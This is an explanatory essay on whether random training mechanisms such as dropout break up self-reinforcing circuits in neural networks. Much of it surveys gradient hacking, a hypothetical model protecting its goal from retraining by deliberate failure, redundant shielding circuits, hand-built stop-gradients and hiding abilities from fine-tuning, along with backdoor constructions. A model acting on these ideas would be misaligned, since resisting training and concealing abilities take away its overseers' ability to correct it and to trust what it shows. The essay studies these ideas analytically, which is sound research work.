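# Can stochastic training mechanisms disrupt self-reinforcing circuits in neural networks?

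## How training changes a network, and where chance enters

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. During training, a computer runs the network on examples, measures how wrong the outputs are, changes the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this many thousands of times. Most of the procedure is fixed arithmetic, but chance enters at several points. The examples arrive in random order, some methods switch off random parts of the network at each step, and developers often average several stages of a run or combine several runs. They do this mainly to make training easier or to get networks that are more accurate on new data. The same randomness might also keep groups of parts from becoming so dependent on one another, or so settled, that further training no longer changes them. Or it might have no such effect,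 or even make these groups sturdier.

### One update step

The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the network is on the training data. The gradient is a list with one entry per weight, and each entry gives the rate at which the loss would rise if that weight grew a little while all the others stayed where they are. Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves every weight against its entry:

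new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient entry

The learning rate is a small number that fixes the length of the step.

A network with two weights can illustrate a training step. The network multiplies its input by a and then by b. The input is 1, and the correct output is also 1. With a = 0.5 and b = 0.2, the output is 0.1, so the error is −0.9. If the loss is half the squared error, it is 0.405. The gradient entry for a is b times the error, 0.2 × (−0.9) = −0.18, and the entry for b is a times the error, 0.5 × (−0.9) = −0.45. A learning rate of 0.1 therefore moves a to 0.518 and b to 0.245. The output rises to about 0.127, and the loss falls to about 0.381. The next step starts from the new weights.

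The gradient entry for a weight measures the loss pressure on it, which is the push that gradient descent exerts on the weight because changing it would lower the loss. In the example, the pressure on b is two and a half times the pressure on a, only because a is larger. If b were exactly zero, a would be under no pressure, however wrong the output, because changing a alone would not change the output.

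Training a large model uses the same rule, usually with refinements that rescale each entry using a record of past gradients. The language model in SK Telecom's *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) has 688 billion weights, and its main training phase covered about 8.2 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words).

### Circuits, and how ablation tests for them

Nobody specifies in advance what a network's weights should compute, so researchers have to work it out afterwards. They usually explain networks in terms of circuits. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research into the internal workings of networks, defines a circuit as a part of the network's computation, made up of components and the connections that carry information between them, which jointly contribute to a particular behaviour.

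*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025), a paper from OpenAI, describes a small circuit in a language model trained on Python code with most of its weights forced to zero. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections, and it decides almost perfectly whether a piece of quoted text should close with a single or a double quotation mark. An early layer turns the opening mark into two signals, one for the presence of a quotation mark and one that is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. In a much later layer, an attention head, which moves information from one position in the text to another, uses the first signal to locate the opening mark and the second to carry its type to the place where the text closes. Neither signal would be much use without the other. This kind of dependence, where each unit is useful only when particular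 others are present, is called co-adaptation.

Gao and colleagues used ablation to test whether these 12 nodes perform the task. Ablation means removing or overwriting a component of a trained network to see what it contributes. When they froze everything outside the circuit at its average value, the model could still do the task, so the circuit is sufficient. When they deleted the circuit and left the rest intact, performance dropped sharply, so it is also necessary.

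Ordinary networks are much messier. In a dense model with the same overall loss, the circuits for such tasks were roughly sixteen times larger. Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of a behaviour's variation, and note that many behaviours use several redundant pathways.

The result of an ablation also depends on what replaces the missing component, as *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) explains:

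- Zero is the simplest replacement, but it can push the network into a state far from anything in its normal operation, and the damage then has little to do with the component's real role.
- The component's average value is gentler. It fails where the values follow a curve, since the average of the points on a circle is the centre, which is not on the circle.
- A value borrowed from another input of the same task avoids that problem, at the price of needing matched pairs of inputs.

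Even a careful ablation can understate what a component does, because other components sometimes immediately compensate for part of its loss (self-repair). Ablation also doesn't explain why the circuit formed or persisted during training. To find that out, a researcher has to compare stages of training or retrain the network with something changed.

### What is random, and when

Chance first enters before training starts, when the weights are given random starting values. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (2026) also lists dropout, random alterations of the data, the order of the batches, and the hardware, which does not always carry out the same calculation in exactly the same way. Not every run uses all of these. In the language-model runs of *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), which used no dropout, the only random elements were the starting weights and the order of the data.

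Three mechanisms act during training, at every step.

Dropout sets randomly chosen units to zero during training. In the original version, described in *Dropout* (Srivastava, Hinton and colleagues, 2014), each training example gets its own random selection, each unit is kept with a fixed probability (often one half), and all units are restored after training. This is the same operation as zero ablation, except that the network keeps learning while units are missing. When a unit is dropped for an example, its weights get zero gradient from that example, so only the remaining weights adjust to correct the error. The stated purpose was to reduce co-adaptation.

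Stochastic depth skips whole layers at random during training and passes their input on unchanged. In *Deep Networks with Stochastic Depth*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2016) used it to train very deep networks, where the gradient otherwise fades before it reaches the early layers. In a network with 54 blocks of layers, about 40 were active in an average training step, and all 54 were active in the finished network. Their preferred schedule almost always keeps the first blocks but skips the last one half the time, so any disruption to self-reinforcing circuits should occur mostly in the later layers.

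Data shuffling puts the training examples in random order, which determines which ones share a mini-batch, the small group used to calculate the gradient for one step. The random difference between that gradient and the gradient on all the data is called gradient noise. It changes only the direction and length of the step, leaving every unit and layer in place.

Weight averaging and model merging come afterwards and combine finished sets of weights. Weight averaging takes the mean of the weights at several points in one run. *A Short Survey of Averaging Techniques in Stochastic Gradient Methods* (2026) gives the standard formula, which counts each point equally. The final base model in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), for example, was a weighted average of recent saved copies from a single run, although its developers call this merging.

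Model merging in the narrower sense combines the weights of separately trained models into one model, without further training. According to *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026), merging works far better when the models started from the same pretrained model, because a given unit then does a similar job in each. Networks trained from independent random starts have their units in unrelated orders, so simply averaging their weights usually produces a network that performs far worse than either.

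Neither operation involves a random draw of its own, so the same saved copies always give the same mean. Chance affects the mean only through the differences it caused among the copies. Averaging also does not change the loss pressure on any weight during the run, unless training continues from the average.

Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 small networks and varied either the starting weights, the order of the batches or the dropout selections while holding the rest fixed. Among networks of nearly equal accuracy, changing the starting weights often produced more disagreement on individual examples than changing the batch order or dropout selections. This would fit the idea that the starting weights determine much of the outcome and later randomness only disturbs it. But the study compared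 predictions and the input features behind them, not the circuits inside the networks.

Starting weights and data order had more similar effects in the language-model runs. With five models per condition, the final loss in *Pre-training under infinite compute* had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the starting weights varied and 0.0072 when only the data order did. Varying both gave 0.0082, hardly more than either alone. These estimates are rough because each comes from only five models. Two networks with the same loss can also differ greatly inside.

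### Three things "self-reinforcing" can mean

The word covers at least three different situations, and chance might well matter in one and not in another.

**Growth.** A circuit may grow faster because it is already strong. For example, two copies of the two-weight network might each have their own input and a target of 1, with both weights starting at 0.5 in one copy and at 0.1 in the other. After one step with a learning rate of 0.1, the stronger copy's output rises from 0.25 to about 0.289, and the weaker copy's from 0.01 to about 0.012. The stronger copy gains almost nineteen times as much, although the weaker one started further from its target. Nam, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, call this pattern "rich-get-richer" and attribute it to the multiplication of the weights, because each weight scales how fast the other changes. The effect disappears if each copy has one weight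 instead of two, and the copy further from its target then changes faster. The effect also weakens when one weight in a pair is far larger than the other, because the larger weight then receives almost no gradient, and it ends once the error is gone.

*Learning Factored Representations in a Deep Mixture of Experts* (2013) reports an early practical example of self-reinforcement in networks that send each input to some of several specialised parts ("experts"). The experts that did best on the first few examples received more of the later ones, trained more as a result, and crowded out the rest. A fixed, non-random cap on how far any expert could get ahead of the average solved the problem. Chance had helped determine which experts got ahead, because it affected which examples came first. The question about growth is therefore whether randomness during training removes a strong circuit's lead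 or only decides which circuit gets it.

A circuit may persist because changing any one part of it would raise the loss or leave it unchanged. Suppose the weights a and b are both −1, which gives the correct output, 1. Flipping the sign of either weight alone would change the output to −1 and raise the loss from 0 to 2, while flipping both would leave the loss at 0. This dependence between the weights is harmless here because the output is correct whether both are −1 or both are 1.

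When both weights are zero, the result is worse, with an output of 0 and a loss of 0.5. A perfect solution exists, but the gradient for each weight is zero because changing one without the other has no effect. Shuffling the data would not help, since the gradient is zero on every example and therefore in every mini-batch. An entrenched circuit is one that stays in place although the training objective favours a network without it. Either kind of standstill could produce one without any foresight or goal on the network's part. Can chance dislodge such a circuit, by creating a gradient where there was none or by carrying the weights past the point where every single change makes things worse?

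**Deliberate protection.** A model might act to keep a trait that training would otherwise remove. This would be a case of gradient hacking, a hypothesised behaviour that the essay *Gradient hacking* defines as a model influencing its own training by using knowledge that the training algorithm does not take into account. It requires far more of a network than growth or persistence, which can arise from the arithmetic of training alone. The question is whether random masks and an unpredictable order of examples would disrupt the attempt, either by breaking up the circuits behind it or by making the next update too hard to predict.

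There are roughly three views on how randomness in training affects such circuits. The first is that gradient descent can remove harmful circuits without randomness, because it already pushes any weight that supports one to change, and the weight eventually will. The second is that randomness breaks up coupled circuits, because a part whose partners are not always present has to become useful by itself or with only a few of them. The third, nearly the opposite, is that randomness favours the circuits that withstand it, so those left at the end of training have spare copies or spread their work over many units.

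## The view that gradient descent needs no help from chance

The first of the three views is that randomness is unnecessary, because gradient descent will weaken any circuit that raises the loss. The arguments for this come mostly from debates about gradient hacking, where the circuit acts in ways that preserve it. That makes gradient hacking a hard test of the view, but an incomplete one, since a circuit that doesn't raise the loss during training is under no pressure from it.

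### A model that fails on purpose

In *Gradient hacking* (2019), the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger imagined a model that has acquired a goal different from the one its developers are training for, and that behaves well in training only to keep that goal. Such a model could check whether its goal still meets some criterion, and give terrible answers if it does not. Any change to the goal would then raise the loss, so gradient descent would leave the goal alone. Hubinger accepted that training would probably delete the check once it was causing the model to fail, so he thought the model had to avoid ever reaching that point.

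A threat that the model never carries out does not enter the gradient. *Extremely naive gradient hacking doesn't work* (2022) explains why. A gradient entry is a derivative, the effect of an infinitesimal change, so a failure that sets in only after a larger change does not affect it. And if a tiny increase in a weight raises the loss at some rate, a tiny decrease lowers it at the same rate. The essay goes slightly too far in calling it impossible for the loss to rise in both directions, since this happens at a smooth minimum, where the derivative is zero. The essay also reports that, as of November 2022, Hubinger no longer endorsed his example.

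Richard Ngo, another safety researcher, had already worked through three versions of the idea in *Thoughts on gradient hacking* (2021). In each, training pushes some trait upwards because more of it lowers the loss, and the model tries to stop this.

Suppose the model fails completely once the trait passes a sharp threshold. Below the threshold the loss keeps falling as the trait grows, so training heads straight for it. Updates have a finite length, and one of them will eventually land on the far side. The model fails, later updates push it back, and it crosses again, until something else in the network changes. (The pushing back requires a very steep slope. Just beyond a perfect jump the gradient would be the same as before it, and the trait would go on growing.)

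A penalty that grows gradually with the trait works better. The trait stops growing where the harm from further failure balances the benefit, and the model keeps failing in small ways. Alternatively, the model could make complete failure increasingly likely as the trait grows. Ngo expected that in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own actions, this would work much like the sharp threshold. The update depends on the reward the model actually received, so the risk of failure has no effect until the model first fails.

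In every version the model ends up failing repeatedly, and this puts the mechanism itself under pressure. Ngo expected gradient descent to weaken either the model's commitment to failing or its ability to notice that the trait had changed. A small formula shows the effect for the gradual penalty. Let x be the amount of the trait, g the benefit per unit, and k the stiffness of the penalty:

loss = constant − gx + kx²/2

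For a given k, the trait settles at x = g/k. The gradient entry for k is x²/2, which is positive, so gradient descent keeps reducing k. With g = 1 and k = 10, the trait settles at 0.1 and the entry for k is 0.005. This pressure is weak but persistent, and it grows as k falls. However, the formula treats the penalty as a single adjustable weight, and Ngo was less sure about a capable model. Many slightly different versions of such a model might all resist, so small changes to the weights would not easily remove the resistance.

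Hubinger replied that a deceptive model would have almost perfect loss. Then g is close to zero, and the trait moves only through random drift and through the built-in tendency of training to favour some networks over others. He thought a gradual penalty would simply work under those conditions. It does in the formula, because when g = 0 the trait stays at x = 0, the model never fails, and gradient descent leaves k unchanged. But noise weakens this result slightly. Whenever a random update moves x away from zero, in either direction, x²/2 becomes positive and gradient descent reduces k, which weakens the penalty against further drift. The formula can't be used to predict how fast this would happen in a real network. If the loss were at its minimum on every single example, shuffling would cause no such drift.

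Ngo doubted that near-perfect loss mattered much, since the real world is too complex for a perfect score and developers can always set harder tasks. In his later essay, also titled *Gradient hacking*, he described the main disagreement as whether a model can create new local optima, points from which every small change makes the loss worse. His intuition was that it can't, because such points are rare in networks with so many weights. He also thought steering could matter even if it did not last, because its effects might persist until developers released the model.

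### Five properties of gradient descent

A more general argument for the first view starts from the update rule itself and does not depend on any particular trick. It rests on five properties of gradient descent:

1. It changes all the weights at once, each according to its own effect on the loss. This includes the weights inside a resisting circuit, those that feed it and those that carry its output.
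2. It takes the steepest way down, which leaves no slack for a circuit to use for its own purposes.
3. It has no memory, so a circuit cannot trade a higher loss now for a lower one later.
4. It uses only first derivatives. A tripwire that would go off if two particular weights changed together therefore has no deterrent effect.
5. It uses the effects of infinitesimal changes, however long the actual step, so a cliff nearby has no deterrent effect either.

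If a circuit H makes another part of the network, X, give wrong outputs, a single step of gradient descent will damage H, scramble its inputs, weaken its connection to X, make X less sensitive to H, and reduce X's influence on the final output. Supporters of this argument conclude that gradient hacking is extremely hard in supervised learning, where each example comes with a correct answer, as long as the examples are independent of one another and of the model's outputs. They think such a circuit probably could not form or last long under an idealised form of gradient descent. They expect genetic algorithms, which try random mutations and keep the better ones, to be easier to exploit because any improvement will do, not just the steepest.

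The five properties describe plain gradient descent correctly, although the usual refinements do keep a record of past gradients and rescale the step. The conclusion is much less secure. A weight can contribute to a wrong output and still have zero gradient, as in the two-weight network with both weights at zero. The fourth property also counts both for and against the conclusion. A method that ignores the joint effect of two weights will set off a joint tripwire, but it will also miss an improvement that requires both weights to change together.

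The argument also has several exceptions. Developers usually clip the gradient, which caps its size. With a cap of 1 and a learning rate of 0.001, plain gradient descent moves a weight by at most 0.001 per step, so a weight of 10 needs at least 10,000 steps to reach zero. A circuit with very large weights could therefore last a long time. In badly conditioned regions, the loss is far steeper in some directions than in others, and a learning rate small enough for the steep directions makes progress along the flat ones very slow. Some architectures contain stop-gradients, which pass information forward but no gradient back. A circuit's effects on different examples might also cancel within a batch. The argument does not apply to reinforcement learning, because the model's outputs influence what it trains on next.

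Developers could spot most of these. They know where the stop-gradients are, they can log which gradients hit the cap, and they can estimate how curved the loss is. Cancellation within batches would be harder to detect.

Clipping and flat regions would protect any settled circuit, whether or not it is goal-directed. Leo Gao adds in *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking* (2021) that developers often stop training very large models before they converge, because further training would use computing power inefficiently. A circuit that gradient descent would eventually remove may therefore still be there when training ends.

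### Two copies of one penalty

The hardest dispute to settle is about redundancy. In the comments on Hubinger's essay, one critic proposed that a model could contain two mechanisms, each able to spoil the output by itself. In a network that tells cats from dogs, one might falsely detect whiskers and the other a cat's eyes. Removing either one alone would barely change the loss, so gradient descent would put little pressure on either.

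Let a and b be the strengths of the two copies, each between 0 and 1, and let P be the resulting penalty:

P = 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b)

The gradient on a is 1 − b, and the gradient on b is 1 − a. If b = 1, the gradient on a is zero, whatever the strength of a. If both are 1, the penalty is at its maximum, but both gradients are zero, so gradient descent changes neither copy. One commenter objected that gradient descent changes all the weights together, so the copies aren't protected just because single changes have no effect. But if no single change has any effect, every entry in the gradient is zero and gradient descent takes no step.

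Everything depends on how close to 1 the copies are, and on what gradient descent has to change in order to weaken them. Take two copies with a strength of 0.999, a learning rate of 0.1 and a penalty that applies to every example. If a and b are themselves weights, each step makes their distance from 1 ten per cent larger, and both reach zero after 73 steps. But a strength might instead come out of a sigmoid, an S-shaped function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and is almost flat at both ends. Gradient descent then has to change the number that goes in. A single copy takes about 10,000 steps to fall from 0.999 to one half, and a pair takes about five million. So redundancy is weak protection by itself, but it greatly multiplies the protection that a flat function already gives. (Dropout would interfere by sometimes switching off one copy, which exposes the other to the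 full gradient.)

In the comments on his earlier essay, *Obstacles to gradient hacking* (2021), Gao tried to show that redundancy cannot work. Suppose a function C(f1, f2) combines the outputs of two identical copies. For the copies to shield each other, the gradient of C with respect to each output must be zero whenever f1 = f2. Now let g(x) = C(x, x), the result when both copies output x. The derivative of g is the sum of those two gradients, so it is zero for every x, and g is constant. Two copies that agree would then have the same effect whatever they output, which makes them useless.

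The critic answered that the proposal contains no special combining function, since the copies act on different parts of the network. This does not help much, because the loss is itself a function of the two outputs and the same algebra applies to it. He also pointed out that C could still vary when the outputs differ, which is true but matters little for copies that always agree. A stronger objection is that Gao's proof, though valid, rules out only a very demanding kind of redundancy, in which the gradient is zero at every shared value. Copies that only output 0 or 1 need a zero gradient only at those two values, and a smooth curve such as 3x² − 2x³ is flat at both while rising from 0 to 1 in between.

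Another reply was that something has to make the two copies act at the same time, and if both depend on the same internal signal, gradient descent can weaken that signal instead. If both strengths in the formula equal a shared signal s, the gradient on s is 2(1 − s). At s = 0.9 this is 0.2, twice the gradient on either copy alone. At s = 1 it is zero, because the gradient reaches the signal only through the copies, and their gradients are also zero. The reply therefore holds for copies that are nearly saturated but fails for copies that are completely saturated, unless the signal affects the loss in some other way.

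However, a completely saturated penalty can't steer training. It stays at its maximum and makes the network worse, but it puts no pressure on the trait it is supposed to protect.

It is also unclear how the second copy would arise, since it adds nothing while the first one works. A defender of the idea suggested both copies might start out as useful general reasoning. A sceptic thought the rest of the network would come to rely on whichever copy was slightly better. Neither had evidence from a trained network.

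### Attempts to build a gradient hacker

Gao had wanted to construct an example by hand, and *Obstacles to gradient hacking* summarises a long discussion among members of EleutherAI, an open research group, about how to do it. In their design, one part of the network performs the training task honestly, and a second, malicious part learns a task of its own. An enforcement mechanism spoils the honest part's output whenever the malicious part does badly. Ideally, training could then lower the loss only by making the malicious part better at its own task.

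For this to work, the gradient has to pass through the enforcement mechanism to reach the malicious part, yet leave the mechanism itself unchanged. Otherwise training will disable the mechanism, or let the second task drift towards something trivial, such as always predicting the same value. The group considered four kinds of shield:

- **Fixed structure.** An attention layer came close to providing the mechanism, but only in an architecture that happened to suit it.
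- **A stop-gradient.** The network might learn a staircase function made of small flat steps, or exploit rounding errors. But a stop-gradient in the enforcement mechanism also cuts off the malicious part.
- **Dependence.** If another component needs the shielded part as it is, training should undo any change to it. This seemed unstable, because that component might do better with a different version.
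- **Multiplication by zero.** This blocks every gradient, and it also stops the shielded part from influencing anything.

The group found neither an example nor a proof that none exists. A commenter on Hubinger's essay described an experiment that also failed. He had trained a network to misread one handwritten digit as another, something like 3s as 8s, while keeping the gradients on those digits at zero. He hoped the error would survive further training on correct labels, but the training fixed it. He said he had not tried very hard.

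*Programmatic backdoors* makes more progress on one ingredient, a stop-gradient built by hand from ordinary network operations, including a sigmoid. A version with ReLU, a simpler function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, does not work in standard networks because training can adjust the slopes of its two ReLUs separately.

The strongest result against the first view is a theorem in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), which proves that every network can be rebuilt so that its gradient is zero for any loss function, and gradient descent then cannot change it. This refutes the general claim that a circuit cannot shield itself while it remains connected to the output. But the construction freezes the whole network, including the useful parts, and the paper describes it as something an adversary would build. It gives no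 reason to expect training to produce such a network.

Larsen and Kwa (2023), in *Challenge*, asked for either a gradient hacker that meets a set of exact conditions or a proof that none can. The network receives its own weights as part of its input, and some of its internal values must equal the gradient. Training from any nearby starting point must lead back to one particular set of weights, even though a better set exists. One proposal was to add a layer that calculates the gradient but has no connection to the output. Training would not restore that layer's weights after a disturbance, because they have no effect on the loss. Another proposal was a network with all its weights at zero, but after a small push, training would leave that point for good, as it would in the two-weight network. Nobody in the discussion produced a solution that Larsen and Kwa accepted.

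Whether training gets stuck at local optima is also an open question. In *Towards Deconfusing Gradient Hacking*, Gao points out that a model cannot change the shape of the loss, since its weights only pick out a point on a fixed surface. A gradient hacker must therefore sit at a local minimum that happens to suit it, exploit some flaw that keeps training from converging, or influence its own training data. For the first case, he imagines a network that gives the best answer 99 per cent of the time and otherwise does something dangerous. It sits at a minimum with a loss of 0.1, although another minimum has a loss of zero. He suspects that training rarely gets stuck at such points, but says he has no rigorous argument. The convergence proofs he found rely on unrealistic assumptions, and one of them excludes ReLU networks.

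A bad minimum of this kind seems most plausible where resistance and useful abilities depend on the same parts of the network. Every small change that weakened the resistance would then also make the network worse at its task. This is a form of co-adaptation that gradient descent alone would leave in place.

### Arguments since 2025

Recent work has mostly shifted to reinforcement learning. *A scheme to credit hack policy gradient training* (2025) says it is widely agreed that gradient hacking is very difficult in pretraining, the long first phase of training on text, but argues that a model can steer reinforcement learning much more easily. *Did Claude 3 Opus align itself via gradient hacking?* (2026) discusses whether the Anthropic model strengthened its own values in this way, mostly without intending to.

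For supervised training, the main additional evidence is indirect and comes from *Can models gradient hack SFT elicitation?*, which considers a model that hides dangerous abilities and then resists fine-tuning meant to bring them out. Researchers on tamper resistance have tried to build models with similar resistance, so that their safety properties survive further training. One method, TAR, optimises the weights directly for this, with full control over the data and the optimiser, but several hundred steps of fine-tuning still consistently undo it. The essay concludes that a model would find the task harder still, because it can act only through its own internal values and outputs.

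This is reasonable evidence about current models, though the essay notes that today's methods may just be poor and are usually applied only after the main training. The evidence also doesn't show whether TAR fails because resistant weights don't exist or because it can't find them. The 2022 theorem shows that such weights exist for suitably rebuilt networks, so for those networks the difficulty must be in finding them.

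Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* (2025) expresses more concern about "boring failures" of fine-tuning than about gradient hacking. Fine-tuning may need more examples than developers have, or may not converge at all in deeply recurrent networks, which feed their own outputs back in many times. Either failure could leave an unwanted circuit in place even if the circuit does nothing to resist training.

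## Two arguments about what random training selects for

Gradient descent alone is bad at removing redundant circuits, because two copies of a circuit can shield each other from it. Dropout interferes with this shielding by training the network with random parts missing. One argument is that this breaks up coupled circuits. The opposing argument is that it favours circuits with spare parts, which would be harder to remove if they were unwanted. Because developers choose the dropout probabilities, simple arithmetic can resolve much of this disagreement.

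### Genes that cannot rely on fixed partners

In *Genes did misalignment first* (2025), Holly Elmore, who has a doctorate in evolutionary biology, compares unwanted circuits to selfish genes. Most animals and plants carry two versions, or alleles, of each gene. Meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, passes on one of the two, and each normally has a 50 per cent chance. Meiosis also swaps stretches of DNA between paired chromosomes, a process called recombination, which places an allele alongside different alleles in every generation.

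Some alleles get into more than half of a carrier's eggs or sperm, which biologists call meiotic drive. *The evolutionary genomics of meiotic drive* (Presgraves, Dawe and colleagues, 2026) describes a block of genes in house mice, the t-haplotype, that males with one copy pass to 90 to 100 per cent of their offspring. Some of its genes disturb the swimming of all the male's sperm, but another partly protects the sperm that carry it. This works only if the genes stay together, because recombination can leave a chromosome with the harmful genes but not the protective one, and that chromosome then disables the sperm that carry it.

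Elmore therefore sees recombination as the main mechanism that keeps genes useful to the whole organism. An allele is combined with different alleles every generation, so its long-run success can't depend on a particular combination, and it does best by contributing to an organism that functions well. She sees no direct counterpart in gradient descent, where the same weights stay together from one step to the next. She compares circuits to meiotic drive if they merely resist rewriting, for instance because any disturbance would raise the loss. She compares models that knowingly protect a goal to cancer.

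The commenter niplav suggested that dropout might be a counterpart after all. It would change some parts of a resisting circuit but not others, which should make it hard for the parts to communicate reliably. However, niplav also expected dropout to encourage redundancy and modularity in such a circuit, which would be unwelcome. In reply, Elmore wondered whether the loss function or the training task might play the role of recombination, but said she couldn't quite make the analogy work. In another reply, she welcomed modularity because it would make networks easier to interpret.

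### Good mixers

Srivastava and colleagues, who developed dropout, had drawn on the same biology eleven years earlier. They gave as one motivation a theory of sexual reproduction by Adi Livnat, Christos Papadimitriou and others. The theory addresses why sexual species aren't outcompeted by asexual ones, which pass on successful combinations of genes intact while sex breaks them up. Livnat and his colleagues proposed that sex favours mixability, the ability of an allele to do well alongside many different genes.

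The Simons Foundation's *Why Sex?* (2010) illustrates this with two genes, A and B, that have three alleles each. Each row gives the fitness of one A allele with each possible partner, followed by its average:

| Allele | With B1 | With B2 | With B3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 7 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| A2 | 1 | 7 | 4 | 4 |
| A3 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4.7 |

In an asexual population, A1B1 and A2B2 take over because they have the highest fitness. In a sexual population that starts with equal shares, A1 is paired equally often with each of the three B alleles and has an average fitness of 4. A3 averages about 4.7, so it spreads, and so does B3. The population ends up with alleles that do reasonably well with any partner, and its fitness is 6 instead of 7.

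The result depends on how common A1 and B1 are at the start. Suppose only A1, A3, B1 and B3 are left, and A1 and B1 each have a share x. With complete reshuffling, the average fitness of A1 is 7x + 4(1 − x), and that of A3 is 4x + 6(1 − x). A1 does better when x is above 0.4, because recombination then brings A1 and B1 together often enough for the pair to take over. So recombination stops new alliances from spreading, but does little against one that is already common. A single network is like a population in which every member has the same genes, so swapping parts between members would change nothing. Dropout can still affect a single network, because it removes partners without replacing them.

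Dropout does resemble recombination in one way, because in both a small sample stands in for a huge number of combinations. In *The power of randomization by sex in multilocus genetic evolution*, Vasylenko, Feldman and Livnat (2020) simulated 2,000 individuals with 16 genes and two alleles of each. Only 4.3 per cent of the 65,536 possible combinations ever occurred. Even so, an allele whose average fitness over all combinations was about 1 per cent higher than its rival's gained on it in 58 per cent of the trials. When the simulation left out random fluctuations in reproduction, an allele with an advantage of 8 per cent or more won at least 98 per cent of the time. A layer of 1,000 units has 2^1000 possible dropout masks (selections of units to remove), and training uses almost none of them, but each unit still works alongside many different partners.

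Biologists quoted by the Simons Foundation thought the theory needed testing against genetic data and was probably only part of the explanation for sex. Their doubts matter little for dropout, because its effects follow from its own mathematics.

### How often a circuit is complete

*Improving neural networks by preventing co-adaptation of feature detectors* (2012), which introduced dropout, was aimed at co-adaptation among several units, and the number of units matters a great deal. If a circuit needs k units, and dropout removes each with probability p, the chance that all of them are present is

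(1 − p)^k

A circuit of ten units is complete 35 per cent of the time when p = 0.1, but only 0.1 per cent of the time when p = 0.5.

Srivastava and colleagues make the same point with conspiracies. Ten plots that need five people each are more likely to cause havoc than one plot that needs fifty. If each person has a 10 per cent chance of failing to turn up, the big plot has a 0.5 per cent chance of going ahead. Each small plot has a 59 per cent chance, so at least one of the ten is almost certain to go ahead.

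The strength with which training favours a circuit also scales with these probabilities. Suppose a complete circuit lowers the loss by 1 and an incomplete one has no effect. With ten units and p = 0.1, the circuit lowers the average loss by 0.35, while a single unit that did the same job would lower it by 0.9. Training therefore favours the simpler solution if there is one. If the task requires ten parts, the larger circuit can still form, but more slowly.

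The same factor applies to a circuit that raises the loss. If dropout leaves the circuit complete only 35 per cent of the time, the circuit does harm only 35 per cent of the time, and the push to remove it is only 35 per cent as strong as it would be without dropout. So dropout slows the removal of a harmful circuit that has nothing else protecting it.

Dropout is much more useful when an incomplete circuit gives wrong answers. For example, two units whose outputs are added together might produce 3 and −2 when the correct total is 1. The second unit corrects the first one's large error, so gradient descent changes neither. Suppose dropout now removes each unit half the time and doubles the output of any that remain, to keep the average total the same. The four possible totals are 2, 6, −4 and 0, and the average loss (half the squared error) rises from 0 to 6.5. Gradient descent on this average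 loss brings both outputs to one third from any starting point, and the average loss there is about 0.17. Even a unit that initially produced the whole total would end up contributing the same amount as the other.

This supports the break-up argument, at least in a simple case like this. The two units no longer rely on each other to cancel large errors. But they have also become identical, which is what we would expect if the opposing argument were right.

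Dropout does not remove every dependence of this kind either. In *Surprising properties of dropout in deep networks*, Helmbold and Long (2016) show that on some simple data sets, where the correct output is the sum of the inputs, training with dropout produces negative weights. They present this as a counterpoint to the idea that dropout discourages co-adaptation.

### Copies that shield each other

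The formula for two copies of a penalty extends to any number. Let m copies have strengths between 0 and 1, and let each copy that is present reduce what is left of the correct output in proportion to its strength. When all of them are at full strength, a copy comes under pressure only if it is present and every other copy is missing. If dropout removes each whole copy independently with probability p, the expected gradient on one copy is

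(1 − p) × p^(m − 1)

| Copies | Gradient without dropout | p = 0.1 | p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.009 | 0.125 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.00009 | 0.031 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.0000000009 | 0.001 |

Dropout makes a pair of copies decay much faster. Two copies with sigmoid strengths starting at 0.999 took about five million steps to fall to one half under plain gradient descent. With dropout at p = 0.1 they would take about 107,000 steps on average, and at p = 0.5 about 40,000. A single copy without dropout takes about 10,000, so dropout removes most of the extra protection that the second copy provides. But ten copies would last for trillions of steps even with dropout at p = 0.1.

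A higher dropout rate exposes larger groups of copies. For m copies, the gradient is greatest at a dropout rate of p = (m − 1)/m. That is 0.9 for ten copies, and few useful circuits could form at that rate.

The size of each copy matters too. A copy that needs ten units fails whenever any of them is missing, which happens 65 per cent of the time even when dropout removes only a tenth of the units. With ten such copies, the expected gradient on each would be about 0.007, which is small but millions of times larger than if each copy were a single unit. Dropout should therefore be fairly good at exposing duplicates of large circuits but poor at exposing duplicates of small ones.

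Removing units at random does not always create a gradient. In the two-weight network, when both weights are zero, removing a unit leaves both gradients at zero, so the weights don't change.

### When randomness becomes part of the objective

Srivastava and colleagues note that training with dropout amounts to minimising an expected loss, the average over all possible masks. A network that works well only when every unit is present has a high average loss, even if its loss without dropout is zero. The opposing argument is that gradient descent will therefore build circuits that survive random removal, because surviving it now helps lower the loss.

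Wei, Kakade and Ma (2020), in *The Implicit and Explicit Regularization Effects of Dropout*, separate this change in the objective from the noise that dropout adds to each update. They trained language models with the gradient averaged over k dropout masks at each step, which leaves the objective unchanged but divides the variance of the noise by k. Performance on new text worsened as k increased, and adding the missing noise back restored it, so the noise has an effect of its own. The changed objective also matters, since models trained with 32 masks per step still overfitted less than models trained without dropout.

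Their mathematical approximation shows what the new objective penalises. For dropout in one layer, the extra loss is roughly

½ × p/(1 − p) × the sum over units of (output² × curvature)

where the curvature measures how sharply the loss bends as that unit's output changes. There is no term for pairs of units, because the masks are independent and those terms average out. To this approximation, dropout penalises a network for relying heavily on any single unit, whether or not the unit depends on others. The outputs 3 and −2 were costly because they were large. This makes it less surprising that Helmbold and Long could find dependence that dropout leaves in place.

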